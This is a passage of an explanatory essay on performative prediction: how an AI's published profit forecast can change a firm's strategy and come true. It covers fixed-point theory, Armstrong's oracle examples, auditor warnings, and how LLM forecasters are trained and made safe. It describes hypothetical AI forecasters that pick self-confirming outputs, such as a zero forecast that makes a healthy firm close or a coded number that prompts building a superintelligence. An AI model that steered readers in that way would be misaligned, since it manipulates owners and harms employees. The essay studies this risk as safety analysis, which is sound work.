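# How an AI's profit forecast can change a firm's strategy and so come true

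## Forecasts that their own readers can make true

A forecast of a company's profit can change that profit, because the company's managers may read it and act on it. Suppose the managers of a healthy firm ask an AI system to forecast next year's profit, and it predicts zero. If they conclude that some disaster is coming and close the business, the profit will be zero and the forecast will have been right.

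Forecasts about people often affect those people in this way, though usually less drastically. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews examples from machine learning. A bank's scoring model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, and the extra cost helps push the applicant into default. A hospital's model can have the opposite effect. It flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, so staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have called prediction that changes what it predicts *performative prediction*, an effect social scientists had already been arguing about for most of a century.

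### What the terms mean

Most of the argument uses a *reaction function*, written g, where g(p) is the outcome to expect after people read a published forecast p and act on it. The *baseline outcome* is what would happen if nobody read any forecast.

A *self-confirming* forecast satisfies g(p) = p, meaning that it is correct, at least on average, after its readers have reacted to it. A *self-fulfilling* forecast helps cause an outcome that would not have happened without it. The two often coincide, but an eclipse forecast is self-confirming without being self-fulfilling, because tourists may respond by booking hotels along the eclipse's path but cannot affect when it happens. A *self-defeating* forecast becomes false because readers act on it. Traffic reports are the usual example, since drivers who hear that a road is clear tend to take it and cause congestion.

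The sociologist Robert Merton named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and gave its best-known illustration, a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency leads some depositors to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and the withdrawals ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived for years. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit.

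Merton required the prophecy to be false at the outset. This condition suits a bank run better than a profit forecast, because a bank is either solvent or not when the rumour starts, while next year's profit is not yet a fact that anyone could be wrong about. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, used a counterfactual condition instead, requiring that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. The forecast of zero meets this condition if an ordinary-looking forecast would have left the firm open. Biggs also required that at least some of the people involved misread what happened, as when depositors think the bank was unsound all along. The definitions above do not need this second condition, but it explains why such forecasts are hard to detect. The managers of the closed firm could easily believe that the AI had foreseen a disaster when none was coming, and with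 the firm gone they could not find out.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory. Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would invalidate it. If a forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for this reaction, readers react to the adjusted forecast, which then needs another adjustment. It isn't obvious that the process ever settles.

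Two papers from 1954 identified sufficient conditions for a public forecast to alter events and still come true. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which have no influence on events, and examined forecasts of market prices. Herbert Simon examined elections, where a published forecast may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both papers found that a correct public forecast exists if reactions are continuous (a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump) and bounded (the outcome stays within fixed limits).

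A drawing shows the reason. Take an outcome between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. Draw a square with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, then add the rising diagonal, where outcome and forecast are equal. The curve of g starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0, and ends at the right edge on or below it, because no outcome exceeds 1. An unbroken curve between those two points has to touch the diagonal, and wherever it does, g(p) = p. In symbols, g(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some p between 0 and 1. For several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used. The curve may also meet the diagonal more than once, and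 Heitzig (2026) regards that as the real difficulty in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*.

The proof also covers self-defeating reactions, which is why it answered Morgenstern. Suppose that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that publishing a share p produces a vote of 0.8 − 0.5p, because some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe. Publishing 60% then produces a vote of 50%. The only correct forecast to publish is 53.3%, which produces a vote of 53.3%, even though the candidate would have won 60% without a poll. Three decades later, Grunberg (1986) still argued in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where a public forecast defeats itself.

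Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) concluded that the major difficulties of social forecasting are "those of private predictions", so that anyone who can forecast correctly in private can in principle do so in public. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement, and so may never find a correct forecast even if one exists. Palacio-Vera also describes a case that reverses the 1954 conclusion, in which the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge. If everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and everyone believes the forecast, then a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not.

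### When reactions jump

Critics have attacked the continuity condition. Suppose a firm's owners put in extra money and effort whenever the forecast is below £5 million, and the firm then makes £8 million. When the forecast is £5 million or more, they relax and the firm makes £3 million. Every forecast below £5 million is then too low, and every other forecast is too high. The curve drops from 8 to 3 at £5 million without crossing the diagonal, so no correct forecast exists.

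Only a sudden drop in the curve can leave the forecaster with no correct answer. If the curve jumps only upwards, it still meets the diagonal, where forecast and outcome match. So if a firm does abruptly better after good forecasts, or abruptly worse after bad ones, there is always at least one correct forecast, however strong the reaction.

The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a letter to a newspaper that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A voter picks one candidate or the other, and a manager closes the firm or keeps it open. The natural reply is that the forecast concerns a total or an average. Among a million voters, each vote changes the result too little to matter, and the probability that a manager closes the firm can rise smoothly as the forecast gets worse, even though the decision is yes or no. This reply works less well for a single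 firm whose owner has a fixed cut-off in mind. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, a 2023 paper on self-reference in markets, says the 1954 result has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics, but also cites others who think smooth reactions are so unlike social life that the result rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different problem in a model of trade under uncertainty. Unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even in economies that are otherwise well behaved.

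Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dealt with the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In the example of the owners above, the forecaster could announce just under £5 million 40% of the time and exactly £5 million the other 60%. Profit is £8 million after the lower forecast and £3 million after the higher one, so it averages 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = £5 million, which is about the average forecast. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can learn such mixtures from experience, whatever the shape of the reaction, provided that outcomes are bounded. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. This result also filled a gap in the 1954 papers, which proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find it.

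The guarantee is only that the forecaster is right on average. In the example, each announcement misses by two or three million. Perdomo showed that forecasts can match outcomes on average under a very wide range of tests and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

### A company whose profit depends on its forecast

Even where a correct forecast exists, it can lie a long way from the baseline. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give a model in which the distance is easy to work out. An *oracle*, in their sense, is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. They imagined 26 companies with baseline profits running from 25 down to 0, whose investors and customers respond to the oracle's published answers, and used them to train a small neural network. A company's profit is 0.7 times its baseline b plus 0.6 times the published forecast:

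g(p) = 0.7b + 0.6p

For a company with a baseline of 6, the first term is 4.2, and the results look like this:

| Published forecast | Resulting profit | Profit minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | +4.2 |
| 6 | 7.8 | +1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | +1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.4 | −0.6 |

An oracle that announces 6 is wrong by 1.8, although the company would have earned 6 if nobody had read a forecast. If the oracle corrects its forecast to 7.8, profit rises to 8.88. Each such correction closes 40% of the remaining gap to the only self-confirming forecast, where the forecast p equals the resulting profit, 4.2 + 0.6p. Solving p = 4.2 + 0.6p gives p = 10.5, which is 75% above the baseline of 6. The percentage is the same for every company in the model with a baseline above zero.

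The gap between the two depends on how strongly people react. If the 0.6 is replaced with 0.9, the self-confirming forecast for the same company is 42, and with 0.99 it is 420. At exactly 1, the line of g is parallel to the diagonal, and they never meet unless something else, such as an upper limit on profit, bends the line.

Armstrong later invented a donor whose reactions have this slope. The donor is willing to give a cause up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000, but first asks the recipient to predict the gift. The donor then changes the amount to £1 less than the prediction. Predicting £1,000,000 brings in £999,999, and predicting £500,000 brings in £499,999. Since the donor cannot give less than nothing, the only prediction that comes true is zero. If the donor instead always gave £1 more than predicted, up to the limit, the only accurate prediction would be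 £2,000,000.

The donor's original intention doesn't affect either result. The first cheque could have been for any sum, and the £1 could be £100 or a penny. If the range is wider, perhaps because the donor is also a regulator who can impose fines, the accurate forecast moves to the new end of the range. Forecasting that end also improves accuracy very little, since a recipient who predicts a million is off by £1, and removing that error means losing the whole gift. Accepting small errors doesn't help either. If anything within £1 counts as correct, every amount from zero to two million qualifies. The midpoint of that range matches the first cheque only because Armstrong happened to pick those numbers.

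Armstrong did not think many donors behave like this. Real gifts usually follow longer deliberation among several people with a purpose in mind, so a prediction changes them very little. When predictions do change the result, as they sometimes do in politics, it was usually close already. He therefore expected a self-confirming forecast to be fairly near the baseline in ordinary cases. This assumes that the forecast changes behaviour only slightly, which is not true when it leads managers to close a healthy firm.

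## The argument that a surprising profit forecast sends a firm to a new strategy

A forecast may barely affect readers with settled plans, but Armstrong (2019), in *Predicting perverse donors*, expected a much larger effect when a forecast gives people the idea of doing something new. For example, if an AI forecasts the price of the most undervalued share on a stock exchange, anyone who reads the forecast has a new reason to buy that share.

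Armstrong thought powerful AIs could be dangerous partly because they might find strategies nobody had imagined. An AI that only makes forecasts cannot carry out such a strategy, but its forecast could lead people to discover the strategy and carry it out themselves.

### Three forecasts for one firm

Armstrong imagined owning a company worth £1 million, with a yearly profit of £100,000, and asking a capable AI what profit to expect next year. (He put some of these sums in dollars.)

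Suppose the AI forecasts zero profit. The owner assumes the AI has foreseen a major problem and gives up, perhaps starting a different business.

Suppose the AI forecasts a profit of £10 million, ten times what the company is worth. The puzzled owner reviews the company's projects. Most are solid and dull, but one is a gamble with an enormous possible payoff. The owner can see no other way to make £10 million, so they cancel everything else and put all the money into the gamble. The project gets funding it never had before and succeeds.

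In Armstrong's most exotic example, the AI forecasts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The owner splits the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, and replaces each number with the letter at that place in the alphabet, which gives SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and builds one. The new AI then brings in exactly the profit that makes the forecast true on average. Armstrong pointed out that the forecasting AI might choose the number only because it is self-confirming, without being malicious or aiming to create a superintelligence.

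This last story is by far the least plausible, and it doesn't explain why the new AI would aim for that particular profit. Armstrong included it because it implies that a forecaster designed only to be accurate could do best by giving the strangest forecast. Forecasts for ordinary businesses miss slightly because those businesses are unpredictable, while a superintelligence might be able to earn exactly the predicted profit. Armstrong left open whether an AI could learn to find such forecasts, and thought that many designs could not. But he expected forecasts of zero, followed by shareholders closing the company, to become "quite standard".

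### What the reader has to work out

None of the three numbers names a strategy. The owner gets from the number to the strategy by reasoning roughly as follows:

1. None of my plans could produce this profit.
2. The forecaster is usually right.
3. So I have missed something, either a threat to the business or a better use for it.
4. What could I have missed that would produce this number?

The argument is strongest when the forecast is higher than the owner's existing plans could explain and the AI has a long record of accuracy. A forecast of £110,000 gives the owner no reason to look for a new strategy, because existing plans could produce that profit. The owner can dismiss a forecast of £10 million from a stranger as a mistake. Suppose the owner thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of having overlooked an option worth £10 million, and that the AI would certainly forecast £10 million if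 such an option existed. If the AI also makes that forecast by mistake for one ordinary firm in 100, the owner should raise the chance to about 9% after seeing the forecast. If it makes the mistake for one ordinary firm in 100,000, the chance rises to about 99%. An owner with a very reliable AI therefore has good reason to start searching for the option, even if the forecast looks odd.

The result of the search depends on which projects the owner has. In Armstrong's story, the company had only one project with that much potential profit. An owner with several would have to guess among them, and an owner with none might carry on as before, which would make the forecast wrong. To forecast the profit correctly, the AI therefore also has to predict the owner's guess.

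The owner has to do far more to make use of the coded number. In pence it is about 19 trillion, which can hold about 44 bits of information, or the answers to 44 yes-or-no questions. The eight letters SUPERINT take up about 38 of those bits, and the remaining 6 are too few for a design, a budget or a warning. The digits also split into numbers from 1 to 26 in 40 different ways. One split gives AIUPERINT and another gives AIBAAFEAHIADT. The owner has to suspect a code, choose the split that looks most like a word and then finish the word. An equally attentive owner might finish it as "superintendent" and hire a building manager. An owner who could build a superintelligence after reading eight letters must already have had nearly everything they needed.

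The forecast of zero asks much less of the reader, who only has to be willing to stop.

### When a message adds to the options

Economists have studied how people's beliefs change when they discover possibilities they had never considered. In Bayesian updating, the standard account of learning, new information rules out some possibilities and makes the rest proportionally more likely, but it cannot add one to which the person had never given a probability. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, built a theory in which the set of possibilities grows.

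The argument starts with the actions open to a person and the consequences the person can imagine. A state is a complete description of how things might turn out, with one consequence assigned to each action. Before reading any forecast, Armstrong's owner might consider two actions (carry on or close) and two consequences (£100,000 or nothing), which makes 2² = 4 conceivable states. The forecast of £10 million adds a third consequence, which makes 3² = 9. When the owner then thinks of a third action, betting everything on the long shot, the total rises to 3³ = 27. Many of these states are impossible, since closing the firm will not earn £10 million, but the owner still has much more to think about than before.

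People can also discover that a familiar action can lead to a familiar consequence they had thought it could not have. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The forecast of zero is closer to this case. The owner knew about carrying on and about earning nothing, but had not believed that carrying on could lead to it.

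Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the discovery of new possibilities lowers the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so their odds relative to each other stay the same. If the owner thought carrying on was nine times as likely to earn £100,000 as to earn nothing, those odds should still be nine to one after the owner discovers the long shot. The rule does not give a probability for the long shot itself. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify what people should believe at the start. But the long shot's probability is the number that matters most to the owner. An average profit of £10 million could come from a 20% chance of £50 million, a 50% chance of £20 million or a 1% chance of £1 billion, and the owner can't work out which from the rule or the forecast.

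The rule suits the forecast of £10 million better than the forecast of zero. An owner who discovers the long shot can still think as well of the old business and drop it only because something better has turned up. But if the owner reads a forecast of zero, he loses faith in the old business and no longer believes the nine-to-one odds. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory so that a discovery can also rule out states that had seemed possible.

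*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) comes closer to describing what this owner does. A person in its model uses whichever theory seems most likely and updates it in the usual way, until something happens that the theory made too improbable. The person then drops the theory and picks the one that is now most likely from the full list. Ortoleva gives the example of an investor whose economic model made a financial crisis almost impossible. After a crisis, the investor may look for a new model instead of adjusting the old one. An owner who thinks "none of my plans could produce this" is in the same position as that investor.

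Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, asks why anyone should keep their old odds after learning that their understanding was incomplete, and shows that even a very small doubt can overturn those odds. Suppose a person gives 99% to one theory and 1% to a rival, and then learns of a new possibility. The favourite theory can be extended to cover it in 100 equally likely ways, but the rival in only one. Each version of the favourite now has a probability of 0.99%, while the rival still has 1%. A person who acts on the single most likely version will switch to the rival, even though there is no new evidence against the favourite. Weighing all the versions together would prevent the switch, because the favourite's versions still add up to 99%. An owner who acts on only one explanation for a baffling forecast makes the same mistake, and could change the whole company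 on very little evidence.

A laboratory experiment by Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, supports part of this picture. Participants saw 20 draws from an urn in which every ball carried a prize of 80 or 190 tokens. The experimenters then revealed a second urn, which contained a new prize, and added its contents to the first. Participants roughly kept the old odds between the original prizes, as the theory recommends. Before the second urn appeared, they had on average given no chance to any prize they had not seen. Those whom the experimenters had warned about possible new prizes valued the gamble more highly, apparently because they were more hopeful than fearful about the unknown.

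So people do tend to overlook what they have not yet seen, as Armstrong's argument requires. But these participants watched the new urn arrive, whereas the owner has to infer from a surprising number that a hidden urn must exist. In later work on the same question, Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann found that people keep the old odds when the new world contains parts of the old one. They contrasted this with cases where the whole regime may have changed, which a forecast of zero seems to resemble more closely.

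### A firm with three options

For example, suppose carrying on earns £100,000 for certain and closing earns nothing. Betting everything on the long shot earns £50 million with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, so its average profit is 0.2 × £50 million = £10 million. The owner reads the forecast and picks whichever option fits it.

| Forecast | What the owner does | Average profit | Median profit |
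|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closes the firm | 0 | 0 |
| £100,000 | Carries on | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| £10 million | Bets on the long shot | £10 million | 0 |

All three forecasts are self-confirming, since in each row the average profit equals the forecast. The baseline outcome is £100,000, because an owner who had read no forecast would have carried on as before. Requiring only that a forecast be correct on average does not favour the baseline over the other two. Most other numbers would be wrong. A forecast of £3 million, for instance, fits none of the options, so the owner would probably ignore it and carry on.

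The forecast of £10 million is an average, and no single firm would make that amount, because each makes either £50 million or nothing. If an AI gave this forecast to 1,000 such firms, about 800 would end the year with nothing and the other 200 would make £10 billion between them, an average of £10 million across all 1,000. An owner who cared only about average profit would welcome the forecast, because the new strategy is worth 100 times as much on average as carrying on. The firm's employees would probably not welcome it, since they would have a four-in-five chance of losing their jobs.

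The £10 million forecast could not come true if the forecaster reported medians. Once the owner bets on the long shot, the chance of earning nothing is 80%, so the median, or middle outcome, is zero. Any forecast above zero that leads the owner to bet on the long shot will therefore be higher than the median.

Reporting medians protects the firm only from gambles that usually fail. If the gamble paid £10 million with probability 0.6, the median profit would be £10 million and the forecast would confirm itself, although the firm would still have a 0.4 chance of ending up with nothing. Reporting medians also doesn't stop the forecast of zero from confirming itself, because a closed firm's average and median profits are both zero.

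### The two meanings of zero

A forecast of £10 million can come true only if the firm has some option that would earn £10 million on average. So an owner who trusts the AI learns from the forecast that such an option exists, even if the firm would never have earned that profit without the forecast. The owner would learn nothing similar from a forecast of zero, because any firm can make zero profit.

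A forecast of zero profit may mean that the business will fail even if the owner carries on, or only that the owner will quit after reading it. In the second case, the owner has learned nothing about the business, and the argument fails at its third step because there was no threat for the owner to miss.

How much a forecast of zero profit should worry the owner depends on how often the AI gives that forecast to sound businesses. Suppose the owner initially sees a 5% chance that a hidden threat will wipe out the profit, and the AI is certain to forecast zero if the threat is real. Let q be the chance that the AI forecasts zero for a sound business because the owner would quit on reading that forecast. After reading a forecast of zero, the owner should put the chance of a threat at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95q).

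| Chance of a zero forecast for a sound business (q) | Chance that the threat is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the AI forecasts zero whenever the owner would make that forecast come true, and the owner is left with the original 5%.

An owner who understood this might not quit. Suppose the owner could close the company and take a job paying £40,000. Closing then makes sense only if the chance of a real threat is above 60%, which requires q to be below about 3.5%. If q were 10%, a well-informed owner would carry on and usually make £100,000, and the forecast of zero would be false. So a forecast that depends on the owner quitting comes true only if the owner believes such forecasts are rare.

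Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, make a similar argument about AIs that only answer questions. A forecast that comes true through its readers' actions will tend to look good to those readers, because people won't take an action they can see would hurt them. They allow two exceptions. Readers may not realise that their own reaction causes the bad outcome, like the owner who takes a forecast of zero as news of a threat. Or the harmful action may make sense for each person separately, as when investors sell because prices are forecast to fall. A company with many lenders could fail in this second way, as in a bank run, even if every lender thought the business was sound.

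Rubi and Johannes also describe real prediction markets on whether a particular person would find a romantic or research partner. Potential partners might take low odds as a sign that the person has a hidden flaw, and so stay away. As with the forecast of zero, people look for a reason behind the number, and their caution can make it true.

### What happens when auditors forecast failure

Auditors' warnings offer some evidence on how often a forecast of failure causes the failure. An American auditor who doubts that a public company will survive the coming year issues an adverse "going concern" opinion, which the company has to publish. *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) uses 20,773 yearly records of public companies from 2000 to 2014, including 1,535 warnings. About 18% of the companies with a warning filed for bankruptcy within a year,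 compared with 1.2% of the rest. The difference may arise because auditors are good at spotting companies that are going under, but a warning can also do damage, for example by leading lenders to withdraw credit or charge more for it.

There are four possible cases for each company:

| | Would survive without a warning | Would fail without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Would survive with a warning** | The warning makes no difference | The warning saves the company |
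| **Would fail with a warning** | The warning causes the bankruptcy | The company fails either way |

Nobody can observe the same company both with and without a warning. Auditors also read confidential documents that researchers never see, so a warned company may have been in worse trouble than its public figures suggested. Papakostas and colleagues estimated the effect of a warning several times, with different assumptions about how much auditors privately know. If auditors privately know very little, a warning raises the average company's chance of bankruptcy by an estimated 10 percentage points. The estimate falls to 4.1 points if they know a moderate amount, and to 0.7 if they know a great deal. If the distribution of private knowledge is lopsided, the estimate falls to 0.3.

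The estimates for single companies also vary. On the moderate assumption, a warning raised the risk of bankruptcy for the theme-park operator Six Flags in 2009 from 3.7% to 5.2%, and the company went bankrupt. A warning raised the risk for the video-rental chain Blockbuster in the same year from 2.9% to 10.7%, but Blockbuster did not file for bankruptcy within the year.

Papakostas and colleagues concluded that warnings do cause some bankruptcies, under plausible assumptions about what auditors know, but the data cannot show which assumption is right. Their method also assumed that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely, which excluded the top right-hand case. This assumption is questionable, because a frightened board may cut costs or find a new lender. It also meant that the estimated effect could only be positive, so the study is more useful for judging how large the effect might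 be than for showing that it exists.

The effect also seems to work differently from Armstrong's story. It was larger in companies with more debt, and some loan contracts automatically raise the interest rate after a warning. The higher rate can cause a company to fail even if no manager concludes that they must have missed a threat.

### When the owner should believe the number

Inferring a hidden threat from a forecast of zero profit is sound if the AI would have forecast zero even with nobody to read it. The inference is also fairly safe for someone who sees the forecast when the people running the company have not, because their reaction cannot have made it correct. The owner is in the worst position to make this inference, because the owner's decision can make the forecast true.

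The owner can still look for the threat before acting on it. Suppose q is 1%, so that the owner puts the chance of a real threat at 84% and would be right to close. Suppose also that a thorough search would uncover a real threat four times in five. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 51%, which is below the 60% needed to justify closing, so the owner should carry on. In Armstrong's story, the owner examines every project with great care after reading a forecast of £10 million, but gives up without checking anything after reading a forecast of zero.

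## The view that a forecaster trained on past records will not steer anyone

Armstrong's argument depends on an AI that would forecast zero profit for a healthy firm, or £10 million for a modest one. A commenter on his post doubted that an AI trained to continue past records could do this. The commenter agreed that a perverse donor would fool such an AI, but thought it could not discover new strategies or make self-fulfilling forecasts, because the records contain nothing of the kind.

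A related argument is that when an AI is trained on past records, its forecast can't affect the profit it is graded against, because that profit is already on file. Suppose nobody gave the owner of the firm with three options a forecast last year, so the firm carried on and made £100,000. Trainers hide that result and ask an AI to guess it. A forecast of £10 million is wrong by £9.9 million and a forecast of zero is wrong by £100,000, although either would have come true if the owner had read it in time. Training therefore pushes the AI away from both.

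The argument about grading is the stronger of the two. Past records do contain forecasts that changed events, including rumours that ruined banks and auditors' warnings that may have ruined companies, and a language model has probably read about many of them. But if all its training questions are about events that have already happened, it gets no reward for causing a bank run.

### How researchers train language-model forecasters

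Most published systems fit this description. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions with known answers from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was still open and showed the model only news headlines from before that date. The model gave a probability p, and its reward was −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% received a reward of −0.04 if the event happened and −0.64 if it didn't. They called the training "online", meaning only that the model saw each question once, in date order.

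On 1,265 later questions, the best version had an average error of 0.190 on this scale, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 model and 0.151 for the market prices. Turtel and colleagues also estimated that betting on the model's forecasts would have made a profit. Those bets were also hypothetical, so they could not have affected the prices or the events being forecast.

Trainers use old questions mainly because they are convenient. *OpenForecaster*, a post about a forecaster of the same name, explains that training on future events would mean waiting weeks or more for a useful signal. Later projects made the same choice. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes training a model on about 10,000 questions whose answers the company had but the model did not. For *AlphaBet* (2026), researchers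 trained a version of OpenForecaster on 52,183 questions with recorded resolution dates between August 2025 and February 2026. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search the web for evidence during training but filtered out anything published after each question's cut-off date.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main exception, a system that trains models on events that have not happened yet. At eight each evening, the system gives a model up to 500 questions that should be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The following evening it looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days of this training.

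These questions were open when the models answered, but Han and colleagues do not describe anyone acting on the forecasts, and no forecast will change the temperature in Dallas. The sceptics' argument therefore applies to any question whose outcome the answers cannot affect, and settled questions are the easiest of these to find.

The argument applies better to specialist forecasters than to the AI a manager is likely to ask. According to Mantic, the most successful entries in forecasting tournaments have combined research tools with general-purpose models that, as far as it knows, nobody had trained specifically to forecast. Developers usually train such models partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rewards an answer for its effect on a reader. Changing a reader's opinion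 of an answer is very different from changing a firm's profit, but it means that these models have learned partly from outcomes their answers could affect.

A forecaster trained only on old questions can also make an extreme forecast by mistake. When Turtel and colleagues used a standard training method without extra checks, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model reasoned that Ukraine would definitely come up and then gave a probability of zero. With extra checks and more training questions, the share of these forecasts was 13.1%. These were probabilities of events, not forecasts of profit, but a mistaken forecast of zero profit could lead a firm to close just as a deliberate one could. The grading argument shows that training doesn't favour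 such forecasts, but they can still occur.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues want to make this convenient feature of current training a strict rule. They propose a system called Scientist AI, built around a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating them on a fixed dataset. The dataset separates direct observations from things people have said, so that the predictor treats "the chairman said profits would double" as evidence about both the chairman and profits.

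Under the rule, training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. This is stricter than requiring that the predictor be trained only on old questions. A company that tried several forecasters for a year and kept the one with the best record would break the rule, even if it had trained all of them on old data, because some of the forecasts in that record might have changed the outcomes.

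The rule allows the developers to add later events to the dataset as ordinary observations for a new training run. If some firms closed after reading forecasts, the next predictor could learn from those closures, but it would not be rewarded for causing more of them.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule, based on symmetry. They imagine a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, and a published forecast that influences the direction. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes itself true, so a predictor could choose forecasts that draw the marker towards position 5. But left and right are mirror images in this example, so a predictor that treats them symmetrically must pull towards −5 on one side as strongly as it pulls towards 5 on the other. It therefore cannot bring the marker to 5 from every starting position. It can still draw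 the marker to the middle, which is its own mirror image.

They proved that the ideal Bayesian answers always respect such symmetries. A half-trained predictor may not, so they require only that the training process treat mirror-image predictors alike. The protection this gives depends on how many symmetries a situation has, and a firm's choices seem to have few. Closing the firm and betting on the long shot are not mirror images, so symmetry alone would do little to stop a predictor from favouring one.

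### What the safety proof covers

Even without a reward for influence, training might produce a dangerous predictor by chance. To limit that chance, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They proved that

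chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion in each group is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof is only a few lines long once C is assumed to exist. It is harder to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but do not prove it, and they say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors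 were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only to give a sense of scale.

The reason for expecting R to be small doesn't apply to Armstrong's firm. A single forecast of zero is enough to close the firm, and if the owner does close it, the forecast was not an error. Bengio and colleagues also leave out harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power, which would include a mistaken forecast of zero.

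Their system has another defence. Before releasing an answer, it estimates how much the answer would raise the odds of a harm its designers have named, compared with giving no answer, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Suppose the owner would close the firm with probability 2% after getting no answer and 90% after reading a forecast of zero. The forecast would raise the odds of closure 441-fold, from 1:49 to 9:1, so the system would probably withhold it. But this works only if the designers listed the closure of a healthy firm as a harm and the predictor's estimate of the owner's reaction is roughly right.

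The system also does not exist yet. The proposal sets out requirements for the dataset and training, but gives no finished method for separating observations from claims.

### Learning from small effects

Armstrong replied to the commenter that forecasters may gradually learn to find new strategies, so we can't rely on them never doing so. A forecast slightly above what a firm would otherwise earn might encourage its staff and raise profit a little. A forecaster that can learn from thousands of these small reactions doesn't need a past record of a firm being transformed.

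Abram Demski, a researcher on AI and decision theory, described how a machine's forecasts could become self-confirming without the machine or its user trying to make them so. He was commenting on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a post about an imaginary prediction machine. In his example, someone often asks the machine what they will do next, and often does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular still.

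Both accounts require the forecaster to keep learning after people start reading its answers. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden thought that a model trained only on data it cannot affect, and then frozen, probably would not seek out self-confirming forecasts. If the model's forecasts affect the results it learns from, he expected enough training to produce a model that finds them. Armstrong's reply therefore does not answer the objection for a frozen model, but it does show how easily a developer could lose that protection by continuing to train on live results.

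FutureWorld already collects forecasts, waits for results and updates its models every day, so it would only need questions about people who read the forecasts to start training on results that the forecasts can change. Its separate daily benchmark includes questions such as which words Google will use on its next earnings call, and Google's executives could choose different words after seeing a forecast. A model would learn much more slowly from annual profits, since each firm supplies one result a year and none after it closes.

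### Allowing for readers without a reward for influence

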